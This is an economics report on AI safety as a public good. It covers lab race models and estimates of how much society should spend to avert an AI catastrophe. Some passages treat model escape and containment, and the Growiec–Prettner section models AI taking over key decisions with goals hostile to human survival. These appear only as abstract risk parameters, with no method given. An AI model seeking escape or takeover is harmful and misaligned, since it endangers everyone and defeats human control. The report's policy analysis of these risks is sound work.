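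A gift may not increase total spending. If B contributes $1 billion out of goodwill, A can cut its own spending to $4 billion, and the total is still $5 billion. Similarly, a donation to safety research may replace what others would have spent rather than add to it.

The countries could agree to split the bill 50/30/20, in proportion to their benefits. Each country's share of the last dollar would then equal its benefit from that dollar, and all three would vote to spend $10 billion. But each country gains by understating its benefits, and nobody can check what they really are.

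Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls Samuelson's condition the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, but only when taxes do not distort people's choices. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.25 because the tax discourages work, the simplest correction is to stop spending where the summed benefits of another dollar equal $1.25, which in the example is at $8 billion.

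Ordinary goods are a special case of the rule. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan points out that nobody else values your bread. The sum then has only one term, and you buy the right amount without help. The gap between private and social returns therefore depends on how much of the sum belongs to other people. In the previous section's example, where the damage cap limited the company's possible losses, the company's term was $200 million out of $2.5 billion.

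### Whose effort counts

Only some public goods can be modelled by adding up everyone's spending. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* distinguishes goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states, goods that depend on the states that contribute least, and goods that one state or a few can supply for everyone. These are usually called total effort, weakest link and single best effort goods.

Imagine three AI laboratories that spend $6 million, $3 million and $1 million on safety, and suppose that each dollar of effective protection is worth $3 to the world. The value of one more dollar depends on the type of good and on who spends it:

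| | Effective protection | One more dollar at A ($6m) | At B ($3m) | At C ($1m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total effort:** published alignment research | $10m (the sum) | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| **Weakest link:** containment of dangerous models | $1m (the lowest) | $0 | $0 | $3 |
| **Single best effort:** a decisive technical solution | $6m (the highest) | $3 | $0 | $0 |

With published alignment research, it doesn't matter which laboratory pays, so a funder should simply look for the most productive team.

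Containment means keeping a dangerous model from escaping or being stolen. If one escape is enough to harm everybody, A's extra security does no good while C remains poorly protected, and A would do better to pay for C's security. Raising C's spending from $1 million to $3 million yields $6 million of benefit for $2 million. B and C are then level, so each further dollar of protection costs $2 because both must spend more. Once all three have reached $6 million, each further dollar of protection costs $3, which equals its benefit, so spending should stop.

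Real containment is less extreme, because several careless developers are more dangerous than one. Suppose two laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a disastrous escape in a year and a third has a 2% chance. The total risk is about 2.2%. Eliminating the risk at one of the careful laboratories lowers the total to 2.1%, while halving the risk at the careless one lowers it to 1.2%.

Blomquist and colleagues' example of a decisive technical solution is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. For such a solution, the table undervalues the smaller laboratories, because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. If each team independently has a 20% chance, a second team raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to 36%, while a tenth adds less than 3 percentage points.

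One rich country might gain enough from such a breakthrough to pay for all of it, but it may still hold back in the hope that another country will pay. The breakthrough protects people only if developers use it. If every developer has to use it, the single-best-effort problem becomes a weakest-link problem once the research is finished.

### AI safety as a global public good

In March 2025, Blomquist and 15 colleagues argued that the safe development of advanced AI may be a global public good, because its benefits cross borders. They also described a prisoner's dilemma between states. All would be better off if all invested in safety, but each may hold back for fear that its competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. The researchers proposed a research agenda but recommended no particular policy.

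Blomquist and colleagues draw much of their evidence from older safety problems. Nuclear safety began with national regulation, and the Three Mile Island accident led to safety improvements within the United States before it contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed similarly. They infer that countries could start with their own AI rules and then work towards international ones.

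Limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed the participation of the countries that used them as well as those that made them. Gaps in AI standards could similarly lead to "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules. In climate negotiations, developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, so the UN's climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues expect poorer countries to have the same worry about AI safety requirements.

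They take the weakest-link lesson from global health, where disease surveillance has to cover every country because an outbreak anywhere can spread. They also cite the COVID-19 pandemic, in which markets supplied too few critical medical goods and governments failed to distribute vaccines fairly.

The nuclear comparison supports a gradual approach only if the early accidents are survivable. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be much harder, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for an AI accident like Three Mile Island.

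Their most important reservation is that shared responsibility may weaken the pressure on the few developers and states that lead the field. Samuelson's condition does not prevent this, because it sets the total amount of safety regardless of who created the danger. In the example above, splitting the bill by benefits would make country C pay 20% even if it had never built an AI model. A rule that made developers pay in proportion to the risk they create could raise the same $10 billion and would keep them accountable.

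Framing safety as a public good could also reduce private spending on it. If society expects a company to pay for all the research and give away every safety advance, the company has less reason to do the research.

### Races between developers

In the models so far, a laboratory neglects safety because others receive most of the benefit. In race models, safety work also takes time, and the first laboratory to finish wins a prize.

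Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case every team gets nothing.

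If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a team's average payoff when n teams compete:

Average payoff = (1/n) × expected safety + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × expected safety

Every term contains expected safety, so all the teams would gain if all were more careful. The competition prevents it. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. By conceding, the rival gets (1 − e)s. It concedes only if:

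s ≤ Δ / e

A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with full enmity (e = 1) can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.4. Anything that makes losing less bad, such as a promise by the winner to share extreme profits with its rivals, makes the race safer.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about each other's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is knows how much safety it would have to give up to catch up.

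**Fixed resources.** *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

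When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Three firms have equal chances of winning a $90 billion prize, but there is a 50% chance that AGI ends in a catastrophe that costs each firm $50 billion. A firm that races expects 0.5 × $30 billion − 0.5 × $50 billion, a loss of $10 billion. If it drops out while the other two continue, and the risk stays the same, it expects to lose $25 billion. So it races, although all three would be better off if none did. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, suggests in its account of the research that this may be why some AI executives warn of disaster and build the technology anyway.

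The model also complicates the case for restricting computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they may use some of the extra resources for safety and so lower the risk. Above the same critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk instead.

**Pacing.** The two models above treat each firm's choice as final. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances on its own at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. When the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

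Two firms that start level with each other and with safety would both rather keep pace with safety than race forever if:

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk. If profits grow by 6% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half its full speed, the threshold is 3% a year.

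Firms may prefer joint restraint and still fail to achieve it, because each may be tempted to break away. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms race when the hazard is low, and permanent racing cannot be sustained when it is high. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. A pause by one firm is useless while its rival races, because the danger depends only on the leading firm. In this middle range, a credible agreement could be worth a great deal and cost very little, since neither firm would want to leave it.

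Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The 2016 result that information is dangerous is compatible with this because teams in that model can't respond to one another after making their choice. Here, a rival can respond when it sees a firm break away.

Some experimental evidence fits the idea that position in a race affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. They took more risks after an opponent had done so, and tended to take fewer when they were ahead. People playing a game are a weak guide to what a company's board would do, but the pattern didn't depend on players liking risk for its own sake.

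Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the two forces that speed up a race. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the business of all three, while arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

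Gan calculates how much safer another month of delay must make the industry before a laboratory will accept it. The measure is the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A rule that bound all three laboratories would keep slowing them until another month reduced the hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory demands 8.3 points:

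- 0.25 points for discounting.
- 0.50 points because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which is the lone payer's error in Samuelson's condition.
- 7.5 points because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

| | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Three laboratories racing** | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing without the prize contest** | 55 months | 12% |
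| **A common rule for all three** | 69 months | 6% |

If each laboratory instead took into account all the hazard it added but still competed for the prize, the probability would be 33%. Competition for the prize is therefore the larger problem in this scenario, although the two forces amplify each other, so their contributions can't be separated exactly.

These results rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories devote half of their computing power to capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest explains 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. The common rule nearly halts capability research, cutting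 it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%. The rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, so it leaves out losses to the rest of the world.

In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if laboratories kept the same speed, but they respond to the lower risk by racing faster. An analyst valuing safety spending who ignored this response would overstate the gain by about a third. For a similar reason, Gan argues that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

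The models differ on how much one careful company can influence its competitors. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's main case, when one laboratory alone adopts the research share set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction the rule would bring if it bound every laboratory. With a smaller prize, modest restraint by one laboratory could make the others speed up.

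Competition can also make companies deploy too slowly, both for society and for themselves. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may rush to deploy first, or may wait to learn from a rival's experience. Knowledge about which deployments are safe is also a public good, and when firms wait, too few of them produce it.

### Safety work that is private, or that speeds up AI

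Not all safety work is a public good. A company that sells a monitoring tool can refuse anyone who doesn't pay, which makes the tool a club good. Companies already have a reason to develop such tools because there is a market for them, so the tools may need less public money than basic research does.

The usual reply is that a private product can also benefit people who don't buy it. The hospitals in the first section of this report gained $20 million from a filter they never bought. Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that patents or trade secrets could restrict access to a testing framework whose failure would harm people far beyond its customers. The useful question is therefore what share of the benefit buyers receive.

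Other safety work, such as research on human feedback, is a by-product of making models useful, so companies would pay for much of it without public support. A $10 million grant for work that a laboratory had already planned frees $10 million of the laboratory's own money, which may go into capability research, and adds no safety. Companies may still do too little of a profitable activity, as the provider does with safety training in Tsoy's model. A grant could help in that case if the funder could verify that it paid for additional work.

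The most serious objection is that some safety research also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of what happens inside a model, known as interpretability, could help people supervise it and also build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues add that "safety-washing", or describing capability research in the language of safety, makes the problem worse.

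Their lists suggest that the problem is uneven:

| Easier to separate from capability research | Closely tied to it |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Technical alignment research |
| Testing protocols for safety properties | Evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident response and documentation | Reliability improvements |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods for supervising AI systems at scale |

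Gan's figures allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Suppose a published technique reduces the hazard by 5% at every stage. On its own, it would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If it also brings the end of the takeoff period forward by a month, the probability rises to slightly above 75%, and the social return is negative even before counting the cost of the research. The break-even point is a little under a month of acceleration, and about the same when the starting risk is 25%. The calculation leaves out any response by the laboratories and the benefits of having better AI sooner.

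One reply is that the acceleration may be much smaller than it looks. If capability researchers would have found the same technique two weeks later, publishing it brings progress forward by two weeks at most, and the technique in the example would still reduce the risk. But the acceleration could also be large, since a method that removes an obstacle for every laboratory could save several months. This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because nobody can observe when someone else would have made the discovery.

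A funder can also favour the work in the left-hand column, or ask researchers to share sensitive results only with trusted intermediaries, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest. Favouring the left-hand column gives lower priority to alignment research, which is in the right-hand column and addresses the risk that developers will lose control of their systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that spillovers also increase the disadvantage of committing to a fixed safety budget before the results of the research are known.

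The effect of a spillover also depends on who receives it. In the 2016 race model, a leader whose private safety work also makes it more capable gains a larger lead and can be more careful. Gan's model gives an argument for complete openness, because if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, so part of the race continues. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

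## Calculations of how much society should pay to avert an AI catastrophe

Under Samuelson's condition, a society should keep spending on safety until the last dollar brings one dollar of benefit. Calculating that amount requires estimates of the size of the risk, the value of the lives at stake and the effect of the spending. In the best-known attempt, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP every year, even if people care only about their own survival.

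### The short argument

US officials value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

The $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. But it would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so it need not come out of one year's income. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. That would be the right budget only if spending it removed the whole risk.

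Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. In response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

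Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a conference. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that people could see who was dying of Covid and what staying at home cost, whereas the danger from AI and the remedy are much less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, and its probabilities are easier to predict.

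### The model

In Jones's model, one person stands for everybody. During a first period of T years, this person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on AI safety x. At the end of the period there is a single chance of extinction, δ(x), which falls as x rises. A selfish person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if there is no catastrophe, and β discounts that future utility to the present. At the best level of spending:

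u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of future life.

This condition can be turned into a share of income. Let s be the share that goes to safety, so that x/c equals s/(1 − s). Let η be the elasticity of the risk, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Multiplying both sides of the condition by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives:

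s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) × c)

The last term is the value of a person's future life measured in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. Jones takes the risk to be 1% and supposes that η is at least 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999% or less. Then:

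0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 180 comes from a large literature on how people trade money for safety, and the 1% is a cautious reading of expert opinion. Jones says only that the 0.01 seems plausible, and Lashkari put question marks beside it in his slides.

For more exact results, Jones needs a formula for the risk. An equivalent way of writing his is:

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

The exponent sT is total spending over the period, measured in years of GDP. The risk without any spending is δ₀. No amount of money can remove more than a fraction φ of it, and each year's worth of GDP removes a fraction ξ of whatever removable risk is left. Jones chose these values:

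| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk of extinction without spending (δ₀)** | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| **Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ)** | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| **Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ)** | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| **Value of a life** | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| **Years until the risk arrives (T)** | 10 | 5 to 20 |
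| **Rate at which extra consumption loses value (θ)** | 2 | fixed |
| **Yearly discount factor** | 0.99 | fixed |
| **Value placed on future generations** | none | none |

### Jones's results

In the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

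| | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| **Initial risk of 0.5%** | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| **Initial risk of 2%** | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| **Only 20% of the risk is removable** | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| **A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk** | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| **A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk** | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| **Life valued at $5 million** | 8.3 | 0.78% |
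| **Risk arrives in 20 years** | 10.2 | 0.62% |

When spending is very effective, the right budget can be smaller, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of computer security. This is why the figure drops to 12.5% when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. In a Stanford article about the work, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

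Jones calculates the 8.1% average by finding the best spending in each run as if the true values were known, then averaging the answers. A government has to choose one budget without knowing those values, and the budget with the best average outcome could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

The runs with zero spending combine a low risk with a poor ability to reduce it. Jones derives a simple approximate test for these cases. Let WTP be the most a person would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a fraction of one year's GDP. Spending should be zero if:

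ξ × T × WTP < 1

In the baseline, a life at the end of the ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption. This is less than 180 because the person is older by then and Jones discounts the future. Half of the 1% risk is removable, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of consumption. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cut-off.

### Caring about other people

Jones's baseline assumes that people care only about themselves. He also tries a version in which they care about a future population the same size as the present one. He assumes that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the value at stake roughly triples. The best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs with zero spending falls from 33.1% to 15.0%. This future population is tiny compared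 with the number of people who might one day live, and economists disagree on principle about whether those people should count at all.

Foreign aid offers another way to estimate how much people care about others, since governments give up some of their citizens' consumption to save the lives of strangers abroad. An AI catastrophe would kill the same strangers, so a consistent government should place the same value on their lives when it decides how much to spend on AI safety. An extension of Jones's model that includes this value, counting only aid meant to save lives, raises his rough estimate of what society should spend from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

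The extension relies on choices that governments have already made, so nobody has to accept an unfamiliar ethical theory to use it. But governments also give aid for diplomatic and commercial reasons, and even health programmes may serve those aims. The extension also keeps Jones's assumption about how well the spending works.

### If the spending is ten times less effective

Suppose that a year's GDP would remove 5% of the removable risk instead of 50%, and leave everything else in Jones's baseline unchanged. His test becomes:

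0.05 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.3

This is below 1, so the best level of spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The model still gives 7.2% of GDP at 20% effectiveness, but it gives zero below about 15%, well before effectiveness has fallen tenfold.

Nobody has measured ξ, and it's hard to see how anyone could. No country has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, and researchers cannot count the extinctions their work has prevented. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones described the short argument as incomplete until we know how effective mitigation is. His range of 0% to 99% reflects this uncertainty, but the simulation treats every value as equally likely, which no evidence supports.

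It is also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so society may not be able to choose safety spending separately from the speed of development. In the model, the two are entirely separate, and income grows the same however much people spend on safety.

### A problem with how the model counts years

Jones's baseline spending also costs more than it is worth under the simple rule he starts from. According to his slides, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. The recommended budget of 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP and would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person.

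The mismatch appears to come from the length of the period. People pay for safety in each of the ten years, and all ten years of spending help reduce the risk, but the model compares only one year's lost consumption with the value of the lives saved. If the cost of all ten years counts, the left-hand side of Jones's test falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best baseline spending is zero. The simulation average would fall too, though measuring the drop would require new runs. The short argument doesn't have this problem because it spreads a single payment of $100,000 over the years.

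Over a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% figure is then correct for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% figure for a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. His model therefore still supports very large spending for anyone who accepts the survey's probabilities, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%, unless safety spending works considerably better than he assumes.

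### Average and marginal effects

The question of effectiveness can be put without any model. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million each their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If a catastrophe would kill them all, spending $1 billion is worthwhile when it lowers the probability by at least:

$1 billion / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in 10 million

Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. To justify that cost, it would have to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that means removing roughly a tenth of it, which many people would find believable.

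Yet a programme can pass this test as a whole even if most of its budget fails it. Suppose the first $10 billion a year would lower the probability by 0.08 percentage points over the decade, and the other $300 billion a year would lower it by a further 0.02. Together, these reductions are worth $3.4 trillion, slightly more than the programme costs. But the extra $300 billion a year costs $3 trillion over the decade, and the reduction it buys is worth only $680 billion. A government in this position should spend only the first $10 billion a year.

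In Jones's formula, each extra year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so there are no especially cheap early gains. In practice there may be some, because a young field with few researchers could have many inexpensive projects that nobody has tried. These would justify a much larger budget than today's even if spending 1% of GDP would be wasteful. But early spending could also reduce risk less than later spending if early research mostly reveals how hard the problem is. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, as easy to justify. By the calculation above, that sum would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 3 in 100,000 to be worthwhile.

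### Whether to build the technology at all

Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI whatever it costs to make it safe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner first ask whether a benevolent planner should allow it. They study transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people, and they describe four events that decide the outcome:

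- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁.
- It takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂.
- Its goals conflict with human survival from the start, with probability p₃.
- Its goals are good at first, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄.

Each probability applies only if the story has got that far. Humanity is lost either soon after the takeover or later, so the total probability is:

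p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no experts who have estimated the four separately, and give their own values only as illustrations.

The good outcomes also differ in how fast the economy grows. If transformative AI never arrives, growth continues much as before. If it arrives but people stay in charge, growth is faster, but slow human decisions hold it back. Only a takeover by AI with good and correctable goals brings explosive growth, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia". This assumption matters because it means society cannot have the largest gains without giving up control.

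The baseline calculation assumes that transformative AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. Under these assumptions, a social planner should accept the technology only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should accept the technology only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner should never accept it.

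The 0.28% threshold is very sensitive to θ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value. The baseline sets θ at 1.5, which limits how good life can get, however rich people become. When θ is 1, there is no such limit, and the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. When θ is 2, the planner would accept only about a 0.001% chance.

The threshold also depends on how far above bare survival people live today. The published thresholds imply that Growiec and Prettner set current consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. People that rich are already close to the ceiling, so they have little to gain from further growth. If current consumption were only 47 times the minimum, the same equations would give a threshold of about 9%. The 0.28% figure is therefore not a general safety standard, but Growiec and Prettner are right that people should take less risk for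 extra wealth when it improves their lives less.

### Paying to remove the whole risk

If nobody can stop the development of AI, the planner has to decide how much to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of consumption that people in a cornucopia would give up every year, forever, to be certain of staying in it. They use θ = 1 for this calculation because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build the technology or pay almost everything to make it safe.

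| Risk after an AI takeover | Largest acceptable payment, % of consumption a year |
|---|---|
| **10% chance of immediate extinction** | 87.5 |
| **The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years** | 93.9 |
| **1% chance of immediate extinction, plus a 1% chance after 50 years** | 25 |

These figures assume 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. For the pair of 1% risks, the payment is at least 12% of consumption for every combination of growth and discount rates in the paper. This is the basis for the paper's finding that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even at the lowest risk estimates.

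The two 1% risks behind that finding apply only after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner associate them with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the overall chance of doom below 0.01%. In their illustration of his view, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of taking over, so the chance of a takeover is 0.5%. Multiplying the expected loss by 0.5% reduces the acceptable payment from 25% to roughly 0.14% of consumption a year, which is still a lot of money but far below 10%.

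These figures exceed Jones's for several reasons. Growiec and Prettner calculate the most a planner would pay for complete safety, whereas Jones calculates the level of spending beyond which another dollar isn't worth it. A thirsty person might pay $50 for a first bottle of water but would still buy only two bottles at $1 each. The payment in Growiec and Prettner's calculation also removes the whole risk, while in Jones's baseline even infinite spending would leave half of it.

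Growiec and Prettner also assume a much larger loss than Jones does. Jones counts the remaining decades of people alive now, at today's living standards, while Growiec and Prettner count an endless future in which consumption grows by 30% a year. Their payments also continue forever, while Jones's stop when the danger has passed. Their results are therefore better evidence of how bad an AI catastrophe would be than of how large a safety budget should be.

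### A price in lost computing services

Safety research uses computing power as well as money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan measures what society gives up for safety by the AI services that customers lose. A laboratory can use its computing power to develop more capable models, make models safer or serve customers. In the reference case, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

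The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project and is the one Gan uses in the race model. It has an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of catastrophe, here meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. A regulator trying to lower that chance can deprive customers of at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, about two months' worth, and can delay any stage of development by at most 12 months.

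With a constant split, this budget raises safety's share of computing power from 5% to almost 15% and lowers the customers' share to about 35%. Safety gets nearly three times as much computing power, but safety knowledge grows only about 36% faster. This is because Gan assumes that half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example when a lab studies models it has already deployed, and the other half has diminishing returns.

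Spending more of the safety budget early is better because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later risk. With such a schedule, a 75% starting probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% starting probability falls to 14%.

The regulator also has to choose who gives up the computing power. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows development. The slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research frees up when the period ends.

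Gan's funding threshold depends on how much of that freed computing power customers could use. If they would receive more than 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff period, delay would hurt them more than giving up some of their current share to provide the extra computing power for safety. Below 63.5%, taking it from capability research does less harm. The threshold rises with the size of the budget, because each further cut hurts customers more. At three times the baseline budget, taking it from capability research does less harm however much customers could use.

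How a laboratory initially splits its computing power also matters. Anthropic's 2026 accounts imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing power does not go to serving paying customers. Gan finds that, on those figures, capability research should pay even if customers could use all the computing power it gave up.

Gan presents these as results for one scenario, not as estimates of what would happen. The fall from 75% to 51%, like Jones's figures, depends on an assumption about effectiveness. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a stricter safety regime, which Gan chose to treat as a pause. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, customers would give up the same services for a smaller reduction in risk.

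### Expert probabilities

All three calculations rely on expert judgement for their estimates of the risk. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% to above 95%, including 0.38% from a group of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. A good record on events such as elections or wars is some evidence of skill, though nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

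Lashkari questions the survey of AI researchers because people tend to overestimate very small probabilities, vivid stories can make a danger seem more likely, and the wording of a question can change the answer. He also quotes critics who think the survey's questions reflect the outlook of people already worried about extinction. These are good reasons to be careful with the 5% and 10% medians, and Jones's baseline of 1% is well below both.

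Jones's results still depend on judgement, even though he runs many simulations. When he raises the top of his range for the risk from 2% to 10%, average spending rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. The choice of range affects the result as much as anything else in the model, and he has no data to base it on.

### What governments pay to avoid asteroids

Governments already spend money to guard against one possible cause of extinction, asteroid impacts. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses the US programme to calculate how highly the country values its citizens' lives. She generously estimates that the programme costs $3 billion over ten years, and she guesses that it lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population in that time by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's model values a life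 at $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon.

Putting Chevalier's figure into Jones's test would lower the result from 3 to 0.3, the same as a tenfold fall in effectiveness, and Jones's baseline budget would drop to zero. But $0.75 million may be too low a value, because the government may be spending too little on asteroid defence. Chevalier mentions a survey in which only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA, and suggests that voters find it hard to judge whether spending on such unlikely events is adequate.

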